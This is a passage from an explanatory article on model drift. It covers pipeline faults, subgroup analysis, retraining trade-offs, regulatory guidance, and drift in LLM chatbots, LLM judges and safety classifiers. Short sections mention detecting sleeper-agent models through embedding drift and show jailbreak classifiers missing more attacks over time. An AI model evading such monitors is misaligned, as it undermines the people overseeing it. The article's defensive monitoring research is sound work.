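Each method worked well for the cause it assumes, but for the other cause it did worse than making no adjustment. When both changes occurred together, making no adjustment gave the best estimate. The two changes probably moved F1 in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. In the worked example, real inactivity raises F1 from 0.80 to 0.87. Precision stays at 80%, but recall rises from 80% to 96% because nearly all the users who leave have stopped listening first. The failed join lowers F1 to 0.45 because only 30% of the users the model then flags go on to leave.

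### Reproducing the fault on old data

Leest and colleagues' own method needs evidence from inside the pipeline, which many systems already log. It has five steps:

1. Record how the pipeline produced each feature, for example whether the join succeeded, how old the data were, and which version of the software ran.
2. Compare these records between the reference data and the current window to find out which parts of the pipeline have changed.
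3. Reproduce each change on the labelled reference cases.
4. Weight the reference cases to match the current population, using only data that the faults did not affect.
5. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known labels.

In the last row of the first table, the log shows that a third of joins failed. Among users whose join succeeded, 40% are inactive, compared with 20% before. The analyst therefore gives inactive reference users a weight of 2 and active ones 0.75, and sets recorded listening to zero for a random third of all reference users. The estimated error rate is then 29%, which is correct.

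The same procedure estimates that fixing the join would lower the current population's error rate by 18 percentage points, to 11%. An analyst who skipped the weighting would overestimate the improvement at 24 points, because the old population had more active users for the fault to affect.

The researchers tested the method on twelve public benchmark datasets and on data about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. They injected three kinds of faults: missing values, outdated data, and changes in how the pipeline codes or calculates features. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

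| Estimator | Twelve benchmark datasets | Subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy is unchanged | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| New method, population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| New method, pipeline fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| New method, both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Across all faults and performance measures, the full method had the lowest error in 27 of 30 comparisons, but its advantage over the simpler estimators was small on the loans. Weighting by population improved the estimated benefit of a repair in every comparison. When four faults occurred at once, the estimates improved with each fault the analysts identified, so a partial log is still useful.

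In a simulation of twelve weeks at the streaming service, with five faults and labels that arrived after 37 days, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, a join of user profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting the payment method codes would have helped most. In week 9, correcting the units of money amounts was the best repair, but it appeared slightly harmful without population weighting. In week 12, replacing outdated activity data would have lowered F1, because the loss of recall outweighed the gain in precision.

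The method missed a sharp decline in week 8. The decline occurred even without the injected faults, and the share of users who left nearly doubled at the same time. Leest and colleagues don't establish the cause, but concept drift would have this effect, and nothing in the pipeline's logs could reveal such drift.

The test conditions also favoured the method. In the main experiments, the researchers specified for the method which faults were present. They also removed values at random, which is how the method reproduces missing values. Real joins often fail for a particular group, such as users who have just moved to a new type of account, and spreading those failures evenly over all users would give the wrong estimate. Nobody has yet tested the method on real incidents.

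### Finding the groups that are worse off

Once the pipeline is working correctly, analysts can rank features by how far they have moved, or look at the cases that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the current window. These methods find the largest changes, which may not be the harmful ones. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a framework that instead looks for any sufficiently large group in which the model has become worse by more than a set tolerance.

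SHIFT separates harm from changed inputs and harm from changed outcomes. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average loss on cases with inputs x in the old data, and Z₁(x) its average loss on such cases in the new data. The change in overall loss is then:

(new average of Z₀ − old average of Z₀) + new average of (Z₁ − Z₀)

Suppose the lender's applicants have shifted to 40/30/30 and the error rate in band B has also risen from 10% to 40%. The overall error rate has gone from 9.5% to 20%. The new mix of applicants accounts for 11.0% − 9.5% = 1.5 points of the rise, and the change in band B accounts for 0.30 × 30 = 9 points. The lender can calculate the effect of the new mix from old labels and new application forms, but needs new labels to calculate the effect of the change in band B.

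An average can hide a badly affected group, so SHIFT makes the same split within groups. For changed outcomes, it works in two steps:

1. On one part of the data, train models to estimate Z₀ and Z₁, and select the cases for which the estimated increase in loss exceeds the tolerance.
2. On the rest of the data, test whether the loss in that group has really risen by more than the tolerance.

Analysts who searched for groups and tested them on the same data would nearly always find one that looked bad by chance. Searching in one part of the data and testing on another reduces this risk. Finding groups harmed by changed inputs is more complicated, but analysts divide the data the same way.

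If SHIFT finds a harmed group, it tests possible explanations. For each feature or set of features, the null hypothesis is that a change involving only those features accounts for the decline, to within the tolerance. SHIFT lists every explanation that the test does not reject, for an expert to investigate. With a small dataset, the test can lack the power to reject many wrong explanations, so they stay on the list. The list may also omit the right explanation because nobody included it among the candidates.

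In one experiment, researchers took a model trained at an academic hospital to predict readmissions and applied it to a hospital that serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both changed inputs and changed outcomes. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found a significant decline due to changed inputs. The apparent difference between patients was partly a difference in record-keeping. The initial pipeline check can easily miss such a fault because every value looks plausible.

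SHIFT needs a lot of data. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a group harmed by changed outcomes 56% of the time. A kernel independence test had a detection rate of 26%, and MMD had a rate of 6%.

### Choosing a response

After locating the change, the operator estimates the harm or measures it on newly labelled cases, using the methods in the previous two sections. The operator then chooses a response based on these findings.

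| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The population has changed, but the error rate is acceptable | Keep the model and record why |
| The pipeline records a feature incorrectly | Repair the pipeline and correct the affected records |
| Risks have risen or fallen by a similar factor for everyone | Recalibrate |
| Outcomes depend on inputs in a new way, and there are enough new labels | Retrain |
| Serious harm is possible, but the cause or size is unknown | Use a fallback |
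| No available version is good enough, or the purpose has gone | Withdraw the model |

If the lender leaves the model unchanged after an alarm, it must still decide whether to update the monitor's reference data. If it keeps the old reference data while the new mix of applicants continues, the alarm will sound every month. Before adopting the new mix as the reference, the lender should measure the model's error rate on it. Otherwise, "no drift" will mean that applicants resemble a population on which nobody has checked the model.

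Recalibration changes the model's probabilities but keeps its ranking of cases. Suppose the model gives default probabilities of 5%, 10% and 20% in bands A, B and C, and new outcomes show that the odds of default have doubled in each. The corrected probabilities are 9.5%, 18.2% and 33.3%. The lender estimates only one number, which takes far fewer labels than fitting a new model. But if defaults rise to 40% in band B and stay at 20% in band C, the ranking is wrong and a single correction can't fix it.

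Sometimes the operator only needs to move the decision threshold. Brady and colleagues describe a breast-screening tool that recommended recalling a substantially different number of women after a software update. The users had to reset the threshold to keep the tool's accuracy acceptable. If a hospital bought its tool from a vendor, resetting the threshold or using the tool on a narrower range of patients may be the only changes the hospital can make itself.

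A fallback can be an earlier model, a simple rule or a human decision, but it should not rely on the data or component suspected of being faulty. If the streaming service switches back to last year's model but feeds it data from the same failed join, the old model will make similar mistakes. Human review avoids this problem if reviewers can see the original records, but a lender with thousands of applications a day may be able to review only the riskiest.

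### When automatic retraining helps and when it does harm

Retraining on an alarm makes sense when the change is real, the new data are correct and labels arrive quickly. In the study of Toronto hospitals described earlier, a model updated when an alarm sounded did better than one updated at fixed intervals. A lender has to wait a year for outcomes, so retraining on the latest outcomes can't teach the model how new applicants will behave.

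Retraining can also build a temporary fault into the model. Suppose the join at the streaming service fails for half of all users, and the model's error rate rises from 8% to 44%. In the faulty data, only 30% of users with no recorded listening leave, because most of them are still active. A model retrained on these data predicts that everyone will stay. Its error rate is 20%, so it passes an automatic comparison with the old model. After an engineer repairs the join, the new model's error rate is still 20%, while the old model's would have returned to 8%. Using the faulty data as the new reference also makes the fault harder to find.

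Even with correct data, retraining can help most people and hurt some. Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict who has public health insurance in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana, where accuracy fell by 13.7%. Retraining the model for everyone raised the overall AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73. But in the group that did worst after this update, AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.66 for an update limited to the group and features that SHIFT had identified. The confidence intervals overlap (0.25 to 0.59 and 0.47 to 0.84). The result is a reason to check retrained models group by group, but it is weak evidence that targeted updates are generally better.

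### *The Window Dilemma*

An operator could also retrain on a schedule and ignore drift alarms. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compares the two approaches on eleven data streams, such as electricity prices, weather and insects' wingbeats. Some models started from scratch when a detector raised an alarm. Another, the Adaptive Random Forest, replaces individual decision trees when its built-in detectors find drift. Two ordinary random forests had no detector and were refitted at fixed intervals, one on the latest batch of cases and the other on all cases so far.

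The Adaptive Random Forest had the best median rank when the online models could learn from each case immediately, but the ordinary forests had to wait for between 50 and 5,000 cases, depending on the stream. The researchers therefore also tested the Adaptive Random Forest and the Aggregated Mondrian Forest, an online forest with no drift detector, on the same schedule as the ordinary forests. The table shows their accuracy on five of the streams.

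| Stream | Adaptive Random Forest | Aggregated Mondrian Forest | Ordinary forest, latest batch | Ordinary forest, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 81.1% | 76.9% | 81.9% | 78.2% |
| Insects, sudden changes | 66.7% | 63.3% | 69.8% | 63.2% |
| Keystrokes | 77.0% | 78.8% | 81.7% | 82.3% |
| Weather | 77.2% | 76.5% | 72.1% | 79.1% |
| Yoga | 67.8% | 75.2% | 62.9% | 79.0% |

On each of the eleven streams, one of the two ordinary forests did best. This comparison slightly overstates their advantage, because an operator has to choose one in advance. The forest that kept all the data beat the Adaptive Random Forest on eight streams, and the forest that used only the latest batch beat it on seven. Old data helped on most streams but hurt on the insect data, where the relation between wingbeats and species changes with temperature.

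A forest that the researchers never retrained did poorly. On one stream its accuracy was 14%, while the forest trained on all cases reached 81%. Drift can't explain the whole gap, because the first forest learned from only 100 cases.

Alarms did sometimes help simpler models. On the insect data with sudden changes, a naive Bayes classifier was right 54% of the time when it restarted every 60 cases, and 64% of the time when it restarted on alarms from the best detector. On the electricity data, the two versions differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

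Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of model often matters more than drift detection. They also argue that drift detection is "ill-posed", because the result depends on the windows and nobody can usually verify an alarm. For example, if band C's share rises steadily from 20% to 30% over 20 months, the two halves average 22.5% and 27.5%, a difference of only 5 percentage points when the share rose by 10. This objection is strong for a detector that has to find when a stream changed, but weaker for a deployed model with fixed reference data, because whether this month's applicants differ from the ones the lender used to measure the 9.5% error rate is a well-defined question.

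The experiments also gave every model the true labels soon after its predictions. An operator who gets labels that quickly can retrain regularly and check each new version, so may gain little from using drift alarms to trigger retraining. The study doesn't test alarms as a warning while labels are missing.

### What official and professional guidance asks for

In its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*, published in June 2021, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asks organisations to decide and document in advance what range of data drift and model drift is acceptable, based on the system's purpose and risks. If drift goes outside that range, they may need to retrain the model. They should also record any corrective actions and their effects, and consider in advance how to decide when to retire a system. For example, a model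 trained on traffic in 2019 might have been of little use during the pandemic in 2020.

The framework gives auditors questions and procedures but doesn't prescribe a statistic or threshold. A documented range makes an alarm harder to explain away, but a range for data drift alone doesn't limit harm, as the loan examples showed. GAO defines model drift as a change in the relationship between inputs and "prediction outputs". That relationship can't change in a fixed model, so an organisation would do better to set its limit on the relationship between inputs and true outcomes.

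The radiology societies use drift as a reason to recheck a model, which fits the evidence better than using it as a reason to retrain. Brady and colleagues suggest that a hospital record the characteristics of its images and patients when it accepts a tool, and re-evaluate the tool when these change in relevant ways. They recommend re-evaluation at least once a year even without an alarm. Hospitals should also have a plan for whom to notify and how to work while staff look for the cause. This is professional advice. When the societies published it in January 2024, they knew of no specific regulatory requirement for manufacturers to monitor performance over time.

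On April 17, 2026, American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models, a letter from 2011. The new guidance appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and is announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its passage on monitoring covers the problem of drift without using the word. It describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If the model doesn't, the bank may need to adjust or redevelop it, or add an overlay, a manual correction to its results. For example, a lender could use an overlay to raise its loss forecast during a recession until it has enough outcomes to refit the model.

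The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance covers conventional statistical models and AI models, except generative AI and AI agents. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the regulators have promised to seek public comment on how banks manage the risks of AI, including those two kinds.

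## What does drift mean for large language models?

A drift statistic for the loan model compares two tables with the same columns, and a year later the lender can check each prediction against one true outcome. Suppose the lender adds a website chatbot that uses a large language model rented from a provider. The lender has never seen the text the provider trained the model on, so it can't use that text as reference data. Customers can type anything, so there are no fixed columns to compare. When a customer asks whether to repay a loan early, several answers may be good, so someone has to judge each answer before the lender can calculate an error rate.

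The language model itself can also change. Its provider can adjust or replace it at any time, and the same question may then get a different answer. The loan model gives the same score to the same form until the lender refits it.

### Three changes that people call drift

People who say a chatbot has drifted may mean that customers ask different things, that the provider has changed the model, or that the lender has changed the instructions, documents or software tools it gives the chatbot. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* gives an example of "data drift" in which a chatbot that used to handle up to 70% of queries now passes almost half to human staff because it can't keep up with changing product lines. The inputs have changed if customers are asking about new products, but if they are asking the same questions about products with new terms, the inputs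 are the same and the chatbot's information is out of date.

The lender can detect a change in what customers ask by comparing recent questions with earlier ones. To detect a change in the model, it can send the model a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals. Sending the prompts both directly to the provider's model and through the complete chatbot helps locate the cause of a change. If only the chatbot's answers change, the cause is probably in the lender's own instructions, documents or tools.

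| What has changed | Comparing customers' questions | Fixed prompts sent directly to the model | Fixed prompts sent through the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers ask | Can detect it | No | No |
| The provider's model | No | Can detect it | Can detect it |
| The lender's instructions, documents or tools | No | No | Can detect it |
| The correct answer | No | No | No |

The last row is concept drift. If a new law lowers the fee for early repayment, customers ask the same question and the model gives the same answer, which is now wrong. The model still passes its tests until someone updates the expected answers. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, cites a test of eight language models on medical questions whose answers change as new evidence emerges. The models did much worse when a question required the current answer, and they often gave an outdated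 one.

### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The provider had disclosed that these versions were different, so the study did not test whether a provider changes a model while keeping its name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, which are online addresses where a provider offers a particular model. They recorded the log probabilities that each model gave to its most likely first tokens (words or parts of words). These numbers vary a little between identical requests, because servers process requests in changing batches and on different machines. The researchers therefore used a statistical rule:

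1. Average each token's log probability over 24 hourly requests, and again over the next 24.
2. Take the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
3. Flag a change if this number exceeds 1.0 and is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean for that endpoint.

They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real.

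On 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, the method detected changes with a ROC-AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test with 100 algebra questions. Running it hourly for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra test. But it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large gateway returned. It can also detect a single step of additional training, which may make no difference to any customer, and it can't distinguish a new model from new server software. *You've Changed* (2025) detects changes from the text of a model's answers instead, but it can't determine why an application behaves differently either. After an alarm, the lender still needs a set of test prompts with graded answers.

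That set has to cover every subject that matters, because a language model can get worse at one subject and not others. In TechTarget's *Site reliability engineers weigh MLOps vs. LLMOps*, the software executive Niall Murphy gives the example of a model that gets the Schleswig-Holstein debate of the 1850s wrong but can still explain how to make pancakes. The overall pass rate can hide such a failure, as with small subgroups of applicants, so the lender should also track the pass rate for each subject.

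A prompt can also change without anyone editing it. Many models come with a template that inserts today's date into the hidden instructions. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six open models on four benchmarks, changing only this date. When they switched from one random date in 2024 to 2026 to another, a median of 6.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%. Accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points between the random dates, because most of these changes cancelled out. None of the eleven evaluation tools the researchers examined fixes the date by default.

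For a lender with 1,000 test prompts, 4.3% means 43 switched answers a day. If each switch is equally likely to go either way, the date alone typically moves the pass rate by √43 / 1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. A monitor that reports every switched answer would raise an alarm every day. When Zahran and colleagues fixed the date and everything else, reruns gave identical text. But customers still get the live date, so the lender should occasionally run the prompts with the live date too.

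### Launch traffic and text embeddings

An operator who lacks the training data can use questions from the first weeks after launch as the reference. An alarm then means that customers' questions have changed since launch, which may have little to do with what the model learned. Early visitors may also be unusual, for example because many are just trying the chatbot out. And unless someone graded a sample of the launch answers, the lender doesn't know how well the chatbot answered the reference questions.

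The operator can then compare the embeddings of new questions with those of the reference questions. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses them to look for hidden malicious behaviour in a model's answers, but the same calculation works for questions:

1. Average the embeddings of the reference texts to get a centre c.
2. For each new text with embedding e, compute the distance d = 1 − cos(e, c), which is 0 if e and c point in the same direction.
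3. Subtract the mean distance of the reference texts and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Flag the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

Average distance from a centre can miss a large change. Suppose half of the launch questions were about credit cards and half about mortgages, with the centre midway between the two groups. If everyone starts asking about mortgages, the average distance stays the same because both groups are equally far from the old centre. MMD or a domain classifier, applied to the same embeddings, would detect this change easily.

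The embeddings also depend on the model that produces them. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) notes that safety classifiers built on embeddings typically rely on the embeddings staying about the same when the underlying model is updated. If the embeddings change, the lender's monitor will register drift even though customers are asking the same things. The lender then has to re-embed the reference questions with the new model, which it can do only if it kept their text.

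*Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, compares prompts with fixed example texts rather than with a centre. Its developers set the alarm thresholds on 100 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. With only 50 harmless prompts, the actual rate of false alarms could be almost 6% even if none of them had set off an alarm. The developers also warn that a fixed set of examples gradually stops resembling what users ask. They suggest adding prompts from alarms that users have confirmed or dismissed, and repeating the whole evaluation on the proposed new set.

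### Topic shares at Microsoft

Topic shares are easier to interpret than distances, and an operator can calculate them without letting staff read private conversations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft uses for this. Inside a protected environment, a language model labels each interaction on 17 characteristics, such as the user's intent, tone and subject. Software measures four more, such as language and length, and only the labels leave the environment.

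The team used a week of real traffic in April 2026 as the reference and checked how well its offline test sets matched it. For each characteristic, they computed:

alignment = 1 − distance / average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares

The distance is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and negative results count as 0. The overall score is a weighted average over all characteristics. For the task of creating Excel documents, a test set that staff had written by hand scored 0.284, while a synthetic set built to match the traffic scored 0.917. The product did worse on the synthetic set, with an average accuracy grade of 3.71 out of 5, compared with 4.29 on the handwritten set. Levit and colleagues conclude that the handwritten set had inflated the grades. That is plausible, but a language model wrote the synthetic queries and another graded the results, so some of the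 difference may come from how the queries were written.

The alignment score is also hard to compare between characteristics. If 50% of real questions are about accounts, 30% about cards and 20% about loans, and the test set has 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is 0.106 and the average after shuffling is 0.163. The alignment is only 0.35, just above the "bad" range, because the test set's shares are so similar that any shuffle of them stays close to the real shares. A test set with equal shares always scores 0, however close the real shares are to equal, because shuffling equal shares doesn't change them.

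Errors in the labels limit the method too. The team generated queries from known labels and had the labelling model classify them. The model often labelled rare emotions such as curiosity as "neutral", so the statistics would understate a rise in curious users. Merging and redefining categories cut the average mismatch from 0.282 to 0.158. A new version of the labelling model could still change the share of queries in each category, even if what users ask stayed the same.

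### Scores from another model, and drift in the judge

Because many questions have no single correct answer, operators often have a second language model, called a judge, grade the chatbot's answers. A fall in the average grade can mean either that the answers got worse or that someone changed the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges in two model families and found a robust improvement at only one step, from a very small model to a slightly larger one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that score essays. Every update changed how strictly the model graded, and none passed an equivalence test for agreement.

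Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals:

| Judge | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Pairs of proposals with tied scores | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, could be chance | 26% | 39% |
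| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 86% | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so choosing the top 30% mostly means breaking ties. The result is close to a random choice, which would replace 70% of the old selection on average. Reading a few of the judge's reviews would not have revealed the problem, because it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same judge did not have this problem with code reviews. Operators therefore have to test a new judge with their own prompt and material.

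Zhang and Yang propose doing this with about 200 calls before switching judges. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the operator can adjust the scale. If the order of the items has changed, no adjustment can restore it, so the operator has to rescore the old items with the new judge. If the scores have bunched together, the operator should not use the new judge. Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds after seeing data from these transitions, then tested them on only two later pairs of judges.

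An audit before switching doesn't help if the provider changes the judge without notice. *Who Drifted* detects such changes using 200 human-graded answers, called anchors. The current judge regrades one anchor for every five live answers. The anchors and their human grades never change, so a shift in the judge's grades on them must come from the judge. If the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm, or within a set number of answers after it, the operator attributes the drift to the judge.

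In the tests, replacing one Gemini model with another raised most average grades by between 0.02 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 answers, they detected it in only 4 of 60 runs on each. When an artificial shift made the judge harsher, the product alarm usually sounded long before the sparse anchors detected it, so the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes on assistant answers to the product.

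Anchors are old questions, so they don't show how well the judge grades new subjects. They also can't replace the random sample of human-graded current answers that prediction-powered monitoring needs to correct a judge's bias.

### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Many chatbots have a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts or answers. Its developers know the training data, and each case has a yes-or-no label, so it is more like the loan model than the chatbot. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how such a classifier's performance changes over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and 19,650 harmless requests, all from 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

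Retraining a jailbreak classifier every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged. This works while attacks change gradually, but Piet and colleagues warn that it fails for completely new attacks, because the classifier labels them harmless and is then trained on those wrong labels. The data are old, and the researchers simulated part of the attack traffic from votes on a website that collected jailbreaks, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

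Text classifiers for other purposes can degrade faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) trained one to predict which forum questions would attract a lot of engagement. Within 52 weeks, its ROC-AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The share of prompts that a classifier blocks is a poor warning sign. Suppose it blocks 100 of 10,000 prompts, and then 200 prompts of a new type of attack arrive and all get through. The block rate falls only slightly, from 1.00% to 0.98%. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) instead use the classifier's internal activations to train two small models, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones, that estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. A lasting rise in likely errors triggers an alarm, and no current labels are needed to detect it.

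They tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, by adding items from categories of harm that the small models had not seen in training. The share of added items rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 added items had arrived. These campaigns were simulated, and a real attack could be sparser. Like other monitors without current labels, it also can't react when the operator rewrites the safety policy and the traffic stays the same.

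### What NIST found about monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the wider problem in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme.

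The report lists the difficulty of detecting drift and declining performance as a barrier to monitoring, along with a lack of high-quality data with known correct answers. It also describes a need for agreed baselines and for thresholds that trigger a review. Participants said that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, often couldn't tell what to measure, and didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Some also didn't know what to do when a monitor found an anomaly. Naveed and colleagues' later review of production monitoring also lists setting thresholds as an unsolved problem.

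AI 800-4 is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often deployed systems drift or how well any detector works. Its one paragraph on drift is based on the paper by Dolin and colleagues and two questions from participants. Rao and colleagues also report that monitoring depends heavily on the use case. This makes a common standard harder to write, because a threshold that suits a lender's chatbot may be useless for a hospital's.
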